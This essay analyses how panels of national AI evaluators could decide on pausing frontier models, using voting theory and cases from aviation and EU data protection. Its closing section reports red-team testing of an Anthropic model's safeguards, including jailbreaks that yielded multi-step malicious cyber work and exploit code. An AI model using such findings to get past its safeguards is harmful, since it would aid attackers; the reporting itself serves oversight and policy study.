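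An institute has reason to copy another's verdict because good testing is expensive and its own verdict rarely decides the outcome. If each evaluator detects 80% of dangerous models, one evaluator's vote on a dangerous model decides the outcome 15% of the time on a panel of five and 5% on a panel of nine. Requiring each institute to file its own results before it sees anyone else's would expose those that hadn't done the work. The institutes could then exchange methods and vote, so the panel would still benefit from the strongest test.

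### Why requiring unanimity can backfire

Governments that want to avoid needless pauses might require every evaluator to agree, rather than a majority, accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms. But requiring unanimity may not reduce false alarms. In the model of criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), it can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise as the jury grows.

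The reason is that a juror's vote matters only when it changes the verdict. Suppose all five evaluators must report a crossing before the developer pauses, and one of them has found nothing. Its vote can change the outcome only if the other four all report a crossing. If those four are following their own tests, the model is more than 99.9% likely to be dangerous at the earlier error rates, so the fifth evaluator should ignore its own test and report a crossing too.

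But every evaluator can reason this way, and then a vote for a pause no longer shows that a test found anything. In equilibrium, where no evaluator can do better by changing its own behaviour, evaluators that find nothing sometimes vote for a pause. On a panel of five who all consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, they do so 43% of the time. In practice, an institute might do this by reading an ambiguous result as positive.

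| Rule and behaviour | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five, each follows its own test | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| All five must agree, each follows its own test | Under 0.0001% | 67% |
| All five must agree, each reasons about being pivotal | 2.0% | 46% |
| All ten must agree, each reasons about being pivotal | 2.7% | 48% |

With these figures, evaluators do best under majority rule by voting according to their own test results. Unanimity with strategic voting leads to more false alarms and more misses, and doubling the panel makes both slightly more common. But even under majority rule, if evaluators think a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, some of them will have reason to vote for a pause against their own results.

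The same logic applies to the strictest-finding rule, which clears a model only if every evaluator does. An evaluator that found a danger changes the outcome only if all the others found nothing. If it believes the others test as well as it does, it may conclude that its own result is a mistake and withhold it. An institute that knows it tested more thoroughly than the others doesn't have this reason to withhold its result.

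Real voters partly behave as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made a jury-like decision. When the verdict had to be unanimous, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. Group decisions fitted the theory less well than individual votes did.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) answered Feddersen and Pesendorfer by examining mistrials and communication between jurors. Communication matters for AI evaluators because they can show each other their results instead of guessing them from an imagined vote. This works best when their governments want the same outcome. A government trying to protect its own company may hide a worrying result or exaggerate the flaws in another evaluator's result.

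### The undecided evaluator

Under majority rule, a developer only has to convince most of the institutes. Suppose that on a panel of five, two are sure to report a crossing, two are sure to clear the model, and one is undecided. If a training pause would cost the developer $3 billion, as in the earlier example, a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that the undecided institute clears the model is worth $300 million. The developer could offer that institute deeper access or extra staff time, or promise its government a data centre. It would gain nothing from answering the two cautious institutes' concerns unless their arguments might sway the undecided one.

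Some of this effort would be useful, since deeper access can improve a test. The panel could keep that benefit by requiring developers to give every evaluator the same access. It could also require evaluators to disclose what their governments receive from developers, though a promised investment is hard to distinguish from ordinary industrial policy. Secret votes would make it harder to reward a favorable verdict, but they would also stop outsiders from checking an evaluator's reasons.

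The strongest argument for majority rule is that one member acting in bad faith can rarely change the verdict. Majority rule also limits the damage from a home evaluator that clears every model its country's companies make. If the other four members are honest and each miss 20% of dangerous models, the panel misses 18% of that country's dangerous models, compared with 5.8% if all five were honest. That is a serious loss, but if the home evaluator decided alone, every dangerous model from its country would go ahead.

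## The developer's home country decides

Under the home-country rule, the verdict of the evaluator in the developer's country binds everyone. In the earlier example, the American evaluator's 0 lets the American company carry on, despite the British and European findings. If only the American evaluator had found that the model crossed the threshold, that finding would have stopped the model everywhere.

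A home state can therefore shield or block its own companies' models, but it has no say over anyone else's. The United States would decide on OpenAI's models and China would decide on Moonshot's, while states without a frontier developer would have no decisions to make.

### Which country is home, and what it owes the others

A developer can have its headquarters in one country, its data centre in another and its parent company in a third. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. If it trained a model in Finland, three governments could claim to be the home state.

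In aviation, the state of design leads on the safety of an aircraft type, wherever the factory is. This is the state with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the design. The state where an airline registers an aircraft decides whether that aircraft may fly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a company's main establishment, which is its central administration in the EU unless another EU office decides how the company uses personal data and can have those decisions carried out.

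Both tests depend on who controls the decisions, and that approach also makes sense for AI. The home state would be the one where the developer decides whether to start or stop a training run, and the state with the data centre would have to help enforce a pause. DeepMind's home would then depend on whether it makes those decisions in London or California, which outsiders may find hard to tell. Governments should agree on the home state before training starts, because a developer that expects an unfavourable finding could otherwise reorganise itself to change which country decides.

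The lead evaluator should at least tell the others that the model exists, send them its test results and draft verdict, and give them time to respond. It should also describe its methods. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so a clearance means only that the lead did not find a crossing with the methods it used.

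### Why the home state might judge best

The home evaluator usually has the best access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the US government early access to their models before the president asked for it in a June 2026 executive order, and Meta was the only holdout, according to a New York Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

The home country may also have secrets that the tests require. An evaluator who knows how real weapons work can better judge a model's advice on them, but governments rarely share such knowledge. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the necessary capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Most foreign evaluators would also lack American clearances.

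The home state can also enforce its verdict, whereas a foreign finding against a training run depends on the home state's cooperation.

These advantages have to be large to justify the rule, because a lone evaluator is as accurate as a majority vote of five only if it is far more accurate than the others. Better access might help it miss fewer threshold crossings, but the home state would still have an interest in its own developer's success, which gives it reason to pause later than would be best for the world.

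President Trump was open about this interest in May, when he refused to sign an earlier version of the order. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reports that he said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737-8 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to explain what crews should do if the tail surface that controls pitch moved by itself, but 737 MAXs kept flying. On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

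China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. If the three had formed a panel whose verdict bound everyone, the strictest-finding rule would have grounded the aircraft worldwide on the 11th, majority rule on the 12th and the home-country rule on the 13th. A two-day delay may matter little for an aircraft, but it would be long enough for people around the world to download an open-weight model.

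The much longer delay was the four months between the crashes, when none of the three grounded the 737 Max, so all of these rules would have let it fly. One reason may be that the others had come to depend on the FAA. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had led to progressively less European involvement in projects the FAA approved. A lead system can thus create the shared errors that make extra evaluators less useful, because if the others trust the lead, they stop testing and cannot catch its mistakes.

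The FAA's own work as lead regulator had serious gaps. After the second 737 Max crash, it asked experts from nine foreign authorities, NASA and the FAA itself to review how it had certified the plane's flight controls. The panel found that the FAA had "limited involvement" in overseeing MCAS and did not know enough about how it worked, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on staff the FAA relied on to approve design changes. Boeing had also failed to brief regulators adequately on MCAS, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

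The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a weakness in the aircraft's certification that AI evaluators could easily repeat. Because the MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, Boeing only had to show that the changed parts, and those the changes affected, met the rules. The FAA followed this procedure, but the procedure did not adequately address the combined effects of many small changes. MCAS, an automated flight control function on the MAX, had changed from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. A home evaluator that tests only what a developer says is new in a model could miss a danger in the same way.

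The regulators also disagreed about when the aircraft was safe again. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, but FAA actions apply only to airlines under its jurisdiction (Boeing, *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation*). Brazil and Canada cleared the aircraft before Europe did (Business Traveler USA, *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies*, 2021). EASA and British regulators lifted their bans on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. China kept the aircraft grounded until January 2023. The dates alone don't show whether China was more cautious about safety or had other reasons to keep an American aircraft on the ground.

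About 20 EASA experts spent around 20 months on the agency's own review, according to EASA (2020). One of EASA's conditions was that it approve Boeing's design changes itself. Boeing also promised further improvements at EASA's insistence, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. The Europeans could insist because they controlled their own airspace, but they would have no such leverage over a foreign training run or an open-weight release.

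### The WhatsApp fine

EU data protection law lets other countries' authorities change the lead authority's decision. When a company handles personal data in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main establishment leads the investigation and drafts a decision. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to file a "relevant and reasoned objection". If the lead authority rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each EU country has one vote.

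The Board has a month to settle the dispute by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the case is complex. If it can't reach two-thirds, a simple majority decides within another two weeks, and the chair breaks any tie. The lead must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

WhatsApp belongs to an American company but has its European base in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission led the case against it. In December 2018 the Commission began investigating whether WhatsApp explained clearly enough how it used people's data. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision proposing a fine of €30–50 million, and eight of them objected. In July 2021 the Board found further breaches and told Ireland to reconsider the amount. That September Ireland announced a fine of €225 million, at least 4.5 times what it had proposed.

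The objections clearly worked, but the other authorities had the advantage of arguing from the Irish investigation, and much of the dispute was about how to judge facts that Ireland had already established. If a home evaluator never brings out a model's dangerous ability, its file will contain nothing that others can use to object, and they would need to test the model themselves.

The case also took nine months from draft to fine. A company can still pay a larger fine after nine months, but a pause that late may come after the model has done harm.

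### American practice in 2026

The United States has been building its own version of home-country control, but it has not agreed to share its findings with anyone. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. This period comes before release to other "trusted partners", according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

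The order creates no licence or approval requirement. But it directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark that determines which models the order covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that agencies also help choose the partners that get early access. Foreign evaluators would find it hard to dispute a verdict based on a threshold they aren't allowed to see.

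On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to about 20 partners that the US government had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. It also said that Sol did not reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework, according to The Telegraph India's *Sol searching*.

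Outsiders cannot tell whether this was a false alarm because the government did not publish a finding. Its criteria for approving customers were also unclear. The Indian Express' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI sent the government a list and received feedback. The company objected to the arrangement as a "long-term default" because it kept the model from defenders and foreign partners. Those partners had to wait for a decision that their own governments had no vote in.

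The episode does show that a home state can act quickly, because a request to one company was enough, and that it has wide discretion. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could "weaponize" the order against companies they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, and Anthropic had sued. The restriction on Sol is weak evidence against that fear, because OpenAI was not in that dispute. But the government had also barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 two weeks earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Outsiders have no published standard against which to compare the two decisions.

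By early December the government had added bodies and procedures for overseeing AI but was little more transparent. It finalised the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October a new Super Intelligence Force began work, with 120 days to deliver its report, and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The civilian evaluator, now called CAISSI, had no permanent head in November. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

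On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography. After assessing the matter with the companies, the agencies concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but they did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The secrecy may have been justified, since naming a weak system could help attackers. But other countries still have to rely on the home country's assessment of a risk to their own banks and communications.

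A day later, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Congress could pass a law making the home country's verdict binding, though that may still be some way off. Gottheimer's bill, introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before deployment, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could deploy the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that a business leaders' group has asked for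 government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### What developers would do

This rule would give a developer a reason to move to a country with more lenient evaluators. Suppose a strict country would pause 30% of the developer's models and a lenient one would pause 10%. If the developer builds two models a year and each pause costs it $3 billion, moving to the lenient country would save it an average of $1.2 billion a year. A move that costs $5 billion would pay for itself in a little over four years.

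Most frontier developers would struggle to move their staff, and the government they are leaving might try to stop them. But threatening to move is much easier, and a government that fears losing a valuable company may relax its threshold without admitting it. A state that wants to attract AI companies can offer a lenient evaluator, as others offer low taxes. Fixing a developer's home country for several years would weaken the threat, but new companies could still start in lenient states.

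A developer that stays in its home country needs to persuade only one evaluator. In the earlier example of majority rule, raising an undecided institute's chance of clearing a model by ten percentage points was worth $300 million. Under the home-country rule, the same increase at the home evaluator is always worth that much, because no other evaluator can outvote it.

Some of what developers do in response is useful, such as OpenAI's call for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the US evaluator. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this call to both real concern about safety and business interest, because large companies can afford the reviews more easily and cheap Chinese models might be shut out. Large developers may also learn the rules first. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an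 incumbent advantage*, mainly large companies have read the unpublished American framework, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

A developer with a friendly home evaluator also has less reason to let foreign ones test its models, as OpenAI and Anthropic's reported reluctance to share new models with the British institute suggests. Foreign test results would have no legal effect and could only embarrass the developer.

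### Would a right to object repair the rule?

A right to object could take several forms. In one, any objection sends the case to a majority vote of all five evaluators, much as in EU data protection. In another, two objections overturn the home evaluator's clearance, but nobody can overturn its decision to pause. The table uses the earlier error rates and assumes that the other four evaluators have full access, report honestly and object whenever their own tests contradict the draft. A shielding home evaluator clears every model from its own companies, while a hostile one always reports that the model has crossed the threshold, whatever its tests show.

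| Rule | Misses: honest home | Misses: shielding home | False alarms: honest home | False alarms: hostile home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home evaluator decides alone | 20% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Any objection leads to a majority vote | 5.8% | 18% | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| Two objections overturn a clearance | 0.54% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 100% |

The first kind of objection turns the home-country rule into majority rule, because the five evaluators vote whenever any of them disagrees, and when they all agree, the home verdict is also the majority verdict. The lead still writes the first draft and organises the evidence, but it no longer makes the final decision.

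The two-thirds stage in the EU procedure would add little to a yes-or-no finding. A verdict with two-thirds support also has a simple majority, so the second vote would produce the same result unless a member changed their mind. The two-thirds stage is more useful for fines, because members can negotiate a compromise amount, and it could help with graded verdicts or the conditions of a pause.

Two objections do more to prevent misses. Even if the home evaluator clears everything, the others catch about 97% of the dangerous models from its country's companies. However, false alarms are slightly more common than when an honest home evaluator decides alone. On these figures, if the home evaluator is honest, anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless pause should prefer this version to a majority vote.

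All of this depends on what the other states can access. If the home state gives them only its own report, they may have no basis to object, and the results move back towards the table's first row. EASA could challenge Boeing's repairs because it ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. An agreement would therefore have to give foreign evaluators the right to test the model, and probably to see the threshold, before the lead's verdict takes effect. Governments with classified benchmarks would find that difficult, though they might share a separate benchmark that reveals less.

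The agreement would also have to specify whether the developer may release the model while a dispute continues. The EU timetable allows about three and a half months from the draft to the final vote, not counting negotiation. If the developer may release the model during that time, an open-weight release makes the vote pointless. If it must wait, one objector can impose a pause of several months. Requiring a second evaluator to support the objection within a week or two would limit that power. In urgent cases, EU law also lets an authority order provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead.

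A hostile home state is harder to restrain. The table's 1.4% is based on the assumption that the United States would let an American company release a model because foreign evaluators had voted to clear it. But the government could stop the company under domestic law, or ask it to hold the model back, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Exercising the right to object can expose a political pause by showing that other evaluators found nothing, but only the home state's courts and legislature can end the pause.

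## One credible finding triggers a pause

Under the single-finding rule, any evaluator on the panel can start a pause alone but needs another evaluator's support to extend it. A state that wants to block a rival's model can therefore delay it by a few weeks at most, and a state that wants to shield its own company can't prevent the pause from starting.

### From filing to expiry

When an evaluator files a finding that a model has crossed a named threshold, reviewers have a few days to check whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the developer pauses for a fixed time, say 30 days, while other evaluators try to replicate the result. The pause continues if one of them succeeds. Otherwise it lapses without anyone having to vote or withdraw anything.

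The developer should not release the model during the credibility check either. Otherwise a developer that expects a pause could publish the weights before the reviewers finish.

The rules could require the filing evaluator to disclose its method, the model version it tested and the logs of the runs that showed the ability. A second team could also rerun the test. Reading the code and logs catches different mistakes from rerunning the test. In the 2024 pilot, the teams found the fault in Singapore's maths scores by comparing code and logs. Rerunning Singapore's program would probably have produced the same wrong number. A rerun is better at exposing a lucky or invented result.

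The check has to be quick. If another institute must build its own test before the pause can start, the developer may release the model in the meantime, and the rule would in effect require two findings. The independent test should therefore take place during the 30-day pause.

Even a rough check of each finding could prevent many needless pauses. If the check rejected half of all false findings and one in ten true ones, the five evaluators assumed earlier, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, would pause 11.9% of harmless models instead of 22.6%. The share of dangerous models that escape a pause would rise from 0.03% to 0.17%.

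Neither the evaluator that filed the finding nor the home evaluator is a good choice to apply the test. The first would accept its own work, and the second could reject every finding against its own country's companies. If neither may take part, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention's votes on inspections, a panel of five has three reviewers left. Requiring only one approval would let an ally of the filing state approve a weak finding, while requiring all three would let an ally of the home state block a strong one. Requiring two seems a sensible compromise, particularly if the reviewers judge only the quality of the evidence and leave the threshold question for later.

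### Thirty days for one finding, 180 for two

Suppose one finding pauses a model for 30 days and a second extends the pause to 180 days in total. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every finding passes the credibility test. At the earlier error rates, a harmless model has a 20.4% chance of receiving exactly one finding and a 2.3% chance of receiving two or more. On average, it would be paused for 0.204 × 30 + 0.023 × 180 days, or about 10 days.

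| Rule | Average pause, harmless model | Average pause, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One finding pauses for 180 days | 41 days | 180 days |
| One finding pauses for 30 days, a second extends this to 180 | 10 days | 179 days |
| Only two findings pause, for 180 days | 4 days | 179 days |

The 30-day stage matters because it starts the pause earlier, which the table doesn't show. In the last column, requiring two findings from the start holds dangerous models back for just as long. But if the developer can release the model while the panel waits for a second finding, a later pause may come too late, and for an open-weight model it certainly does.

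If ten of 100 models are dangerous, the 30-day first stage pauses the 90 harmless ones for a total of about 550 days. If a second finding would otherwise take a month to arrive, the stage also keeps the ten dangerous models off the market for a total of about 300 days. It is worth having if a day with a dangerous model on the market does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a day of needless pause. If second findings usually arrive within ten days, the stage keeps dangerous models off the market for only 100 days, and the harm must be more than 5.5 times as great. Either ratio seems easy to defend for biological weapons.

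The two-stage rule also makes a false finding less attractive. In the earlier example, a hostile state could expect to gain 8.1 under the strictest-finding rule, more than its expected penalty of 6. If the value of a pause to that state is proportional to its length, the two-stage rule cuts the expected gain to 2.8.

Evaluators could still impose consecutive pauses. If five institutes filed one after another, they could pause a model for 150 days without ever agreeing. A second 30-day pause over the same threshold should therefore require new evidence.

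The pause should lapse by default only if the other evaluators are good enough to find what the first one found. Otherwise weak evaluators could overrule a strong one, as they can under majority rule. Before the pause can lapse, the others should therefore have to run the first evaluator's test and, if they get the same result, explain what is wrong with the test.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a similar trigger for companies. Their scheme has five steps:

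1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models, restrict access to similar models they have already released and hold back related research.
4. The developer analyses the capability and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the danger threshold that triggered the pause.

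The third step goes much further than the single-finding rule, which pauses one model, because it stops every developer. This addresses the worry that a pause puts a careful developer at a disadvantage while its rivals catch up, but it also means that a mistaken finding stops everyone. If five developers each submit one harmless model to the five evaluators, and any finding stops everyone, the chance of at least one general pause is 72%.

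The fifth step puts the burden of proof on the developer, which stays paused until it can show that the model is safe enough. Under the single-finding rule, the burden falls on the evaluators, who must confirm the danger within 30 days. Alaga and Schuett's version makes more sense after a second finding, when the panel has good reason to think the danger is real, but after a single unconfirmed finding it would bring back the indefinite veto.

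Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, which is the easiest version to start and the weakest. They could sign a contract with each other that penalizes anyone who breaks it. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it reports a failure in any of their models. Or the law could require all of this, with a regulator deciding when work resumes. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be good and what is achievable, and that legislation should follow eventually.

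A system of national evaluators resembles a variation that the paper mentions only briefly, in which different developers use different auditors and a failure reported by any auditor starts the pause. Under this variation, the paper argues, auditors who run different tests will struggle to agree on a danger threshold, and a developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. The paper also warns that a leading developer could trigger pauses dishonestly to hold back its competitors. As a remedy, it proposes open testing and protection for whistleblowers, because faking a result would take several teams, any of which might reveal it.

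Companies that agree with each other to stop work may be breaking competition law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade in the United States. Alaga and Schuett reply that developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it with the others, and warn each other of a danger without mentioning plans to pause. An auditor or regulator could also pass on the warnings, so that competitors never speak directly. They concede that American courts may not excuse an anticompetitive scheme on the grounds that it serves the public, and they suggest consulting the authorities or seeking a limited exemption, for which there are precedents in other industries.

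The first of these replies is weak, because a developer that will pause only if its rivals do needs some assurance that they will, and giving that assurance looks a lot like an agreement. Using an intermediary is more convincing. A government-ordered pause should avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the law and would not need to agree on anything.

### The unilateralist's curse

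Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the main theoretical objection in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people want the same outcome, each can take some step alone, and each estimates its value with some error. The step happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the person who overrates it most decides for everybody. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that somebody takes a harmful step, even if nobody is selfish or careless.

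Suppose that pausing a model would do 1 unit of net harm, and that each evaluator's estimate of the effect has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single evaluator would wrongly favour the pause 16% of the time. At least one would do so 58% of the time in a group of five, and 82% of the time in a group of ten. The strictest-finding rule produces false alarms for the same reason.

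Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. Someone about to act alone can treat the others' inaction as a sign that their own judgment is mistaken. Or the group can defer to a procedure such as a majority vote. The two-stage rule lets one evaluator act first but requires it to share its evidence straight afterwards, so even the most mistaken evaluator can impose a pause of at most 30 days on its own.

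The curse applies to releases as well. If several developers have similar models, the one that is most optimistic about safety is likely to release first, whatever the others think. Giving each evaluator the power to pause counters each developer's power to release. A needless pause is easier to undo than a mistaken release, because the pause ends after a month and nobody can recall published weights. That difference supports a quick first stage, but it gives no reason to let one evaluator decide the final outcome.

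### Temporary bans in Europe

Article 66 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already contains a two-stage rule of this kind. An authority that imposes urgent three-month measures in its own territory must give the other authorities its reasons. If it wants lasting measures, it can ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent decision. The Board then decides within two weeks by simple majority.

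At the second stage, the Board has ruled both for and against national authorities. In May 2021 Hamburg's authority barred Facebook from using the data of German WhatsApp users for its own purposes for three months, and then asked the Board for final measures. The Board decided that Hamburg had not shown the necessary infringement and urgency. It asked the Irish authority to investigate, and Hamburg's ban lapsed. In July 2023 Norway's authority imposed a three-month ban on certain behavioural advertising by Meta on Facebook and Instagram. That October the Board sided with Norway and told the Irish authority to extend the ban to all 30 countries of the European Economic Area. A panel of AI evaluators would want roughly the same process, in which one member's finding triggers a temporary pause and the panel then decides whether to extend it.

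Italy's suspension of ChatGPT shows what can happen without a second stage. On 30 March 2023 the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. It cited, among other things, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, it had no lead authority, and each country could act on its own. Other authorities opened inquiries and the Board set up a task force, but no other EU country imposed a ban. The Garante published a list of conditions, OpenAI made changes, and it restored the service in Italy on 28 April, a day before a 30-day pause would have expired.

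A single cautious authority had obtained improvements in about a month with little burden on anyone outside Italy, but a finding against a training run or an open-weight release would burden everyone.

The EU AI Act uses a weaker trigger, which starts an investigation but leaves the model on the market until the Commission acts. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to state the facts and its reasons. The Commission may then request information and evaluate the model. One expert can't send an alert alone, because the panel issues it as a body, under voting procedures that the Act leaves to separate implementing rules.

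### Claude Fable 5

The closest real case to a single-finding pause happened in the United States in June 2026. Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Outside testers had already examined both. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and judged it capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside them. The model completed one simulated attack from start to finish in six of ten attempts, the same number as its predecessor, but made little progress on a simulated industrial control system. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its compliance framework's two cyber risk tiers because the upper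 tier requires fully autonomous operations with novel offensive methods.

AISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours it found a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards, that worked for single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. AISI described these as interim results from a compressed testing window, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

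Other testers had less success. In a public contest, attackers made about 100,000 attempts on an older model with very similar safeguards and found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. Trajectory Labs got that older model to exploit a flaw in Firefox, but needed five days to adapt its approach to the final safeguards. 10a Labs failed after about 20 hours. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all cyber tasks. Anthropic reported these results itself and acknowledged that the contest rules made automated attacks difficult.

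On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to do so, without explaining the threat.

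At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. It required a licence before the company could export either model or give access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the step unprecedented. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide, three days after launch.

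The finding behind the order concerned Fable 5's safeguards. The underlying model's capabilities were already known, and nobody claimed that it had crossed a new capability threshold. The distinction matters because how serious a jailbreak is depends on what it lets people do. The Amazon researchers had obtained descriptions of several software vulnerabilities and code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the models.

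Anthropic had an interest in this result, but an outside expert agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the researchers' findings. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

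The Commerce Department has not published its own assessment. S&P Global (2026) reports that its under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Anthropic, however, says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts could both be true, since strong safeguards may still leave more risk than a government will accept. CAISI's own view isn't public.

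The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he announced that the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had evaluated the remaining risks and withdrawn the controls (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

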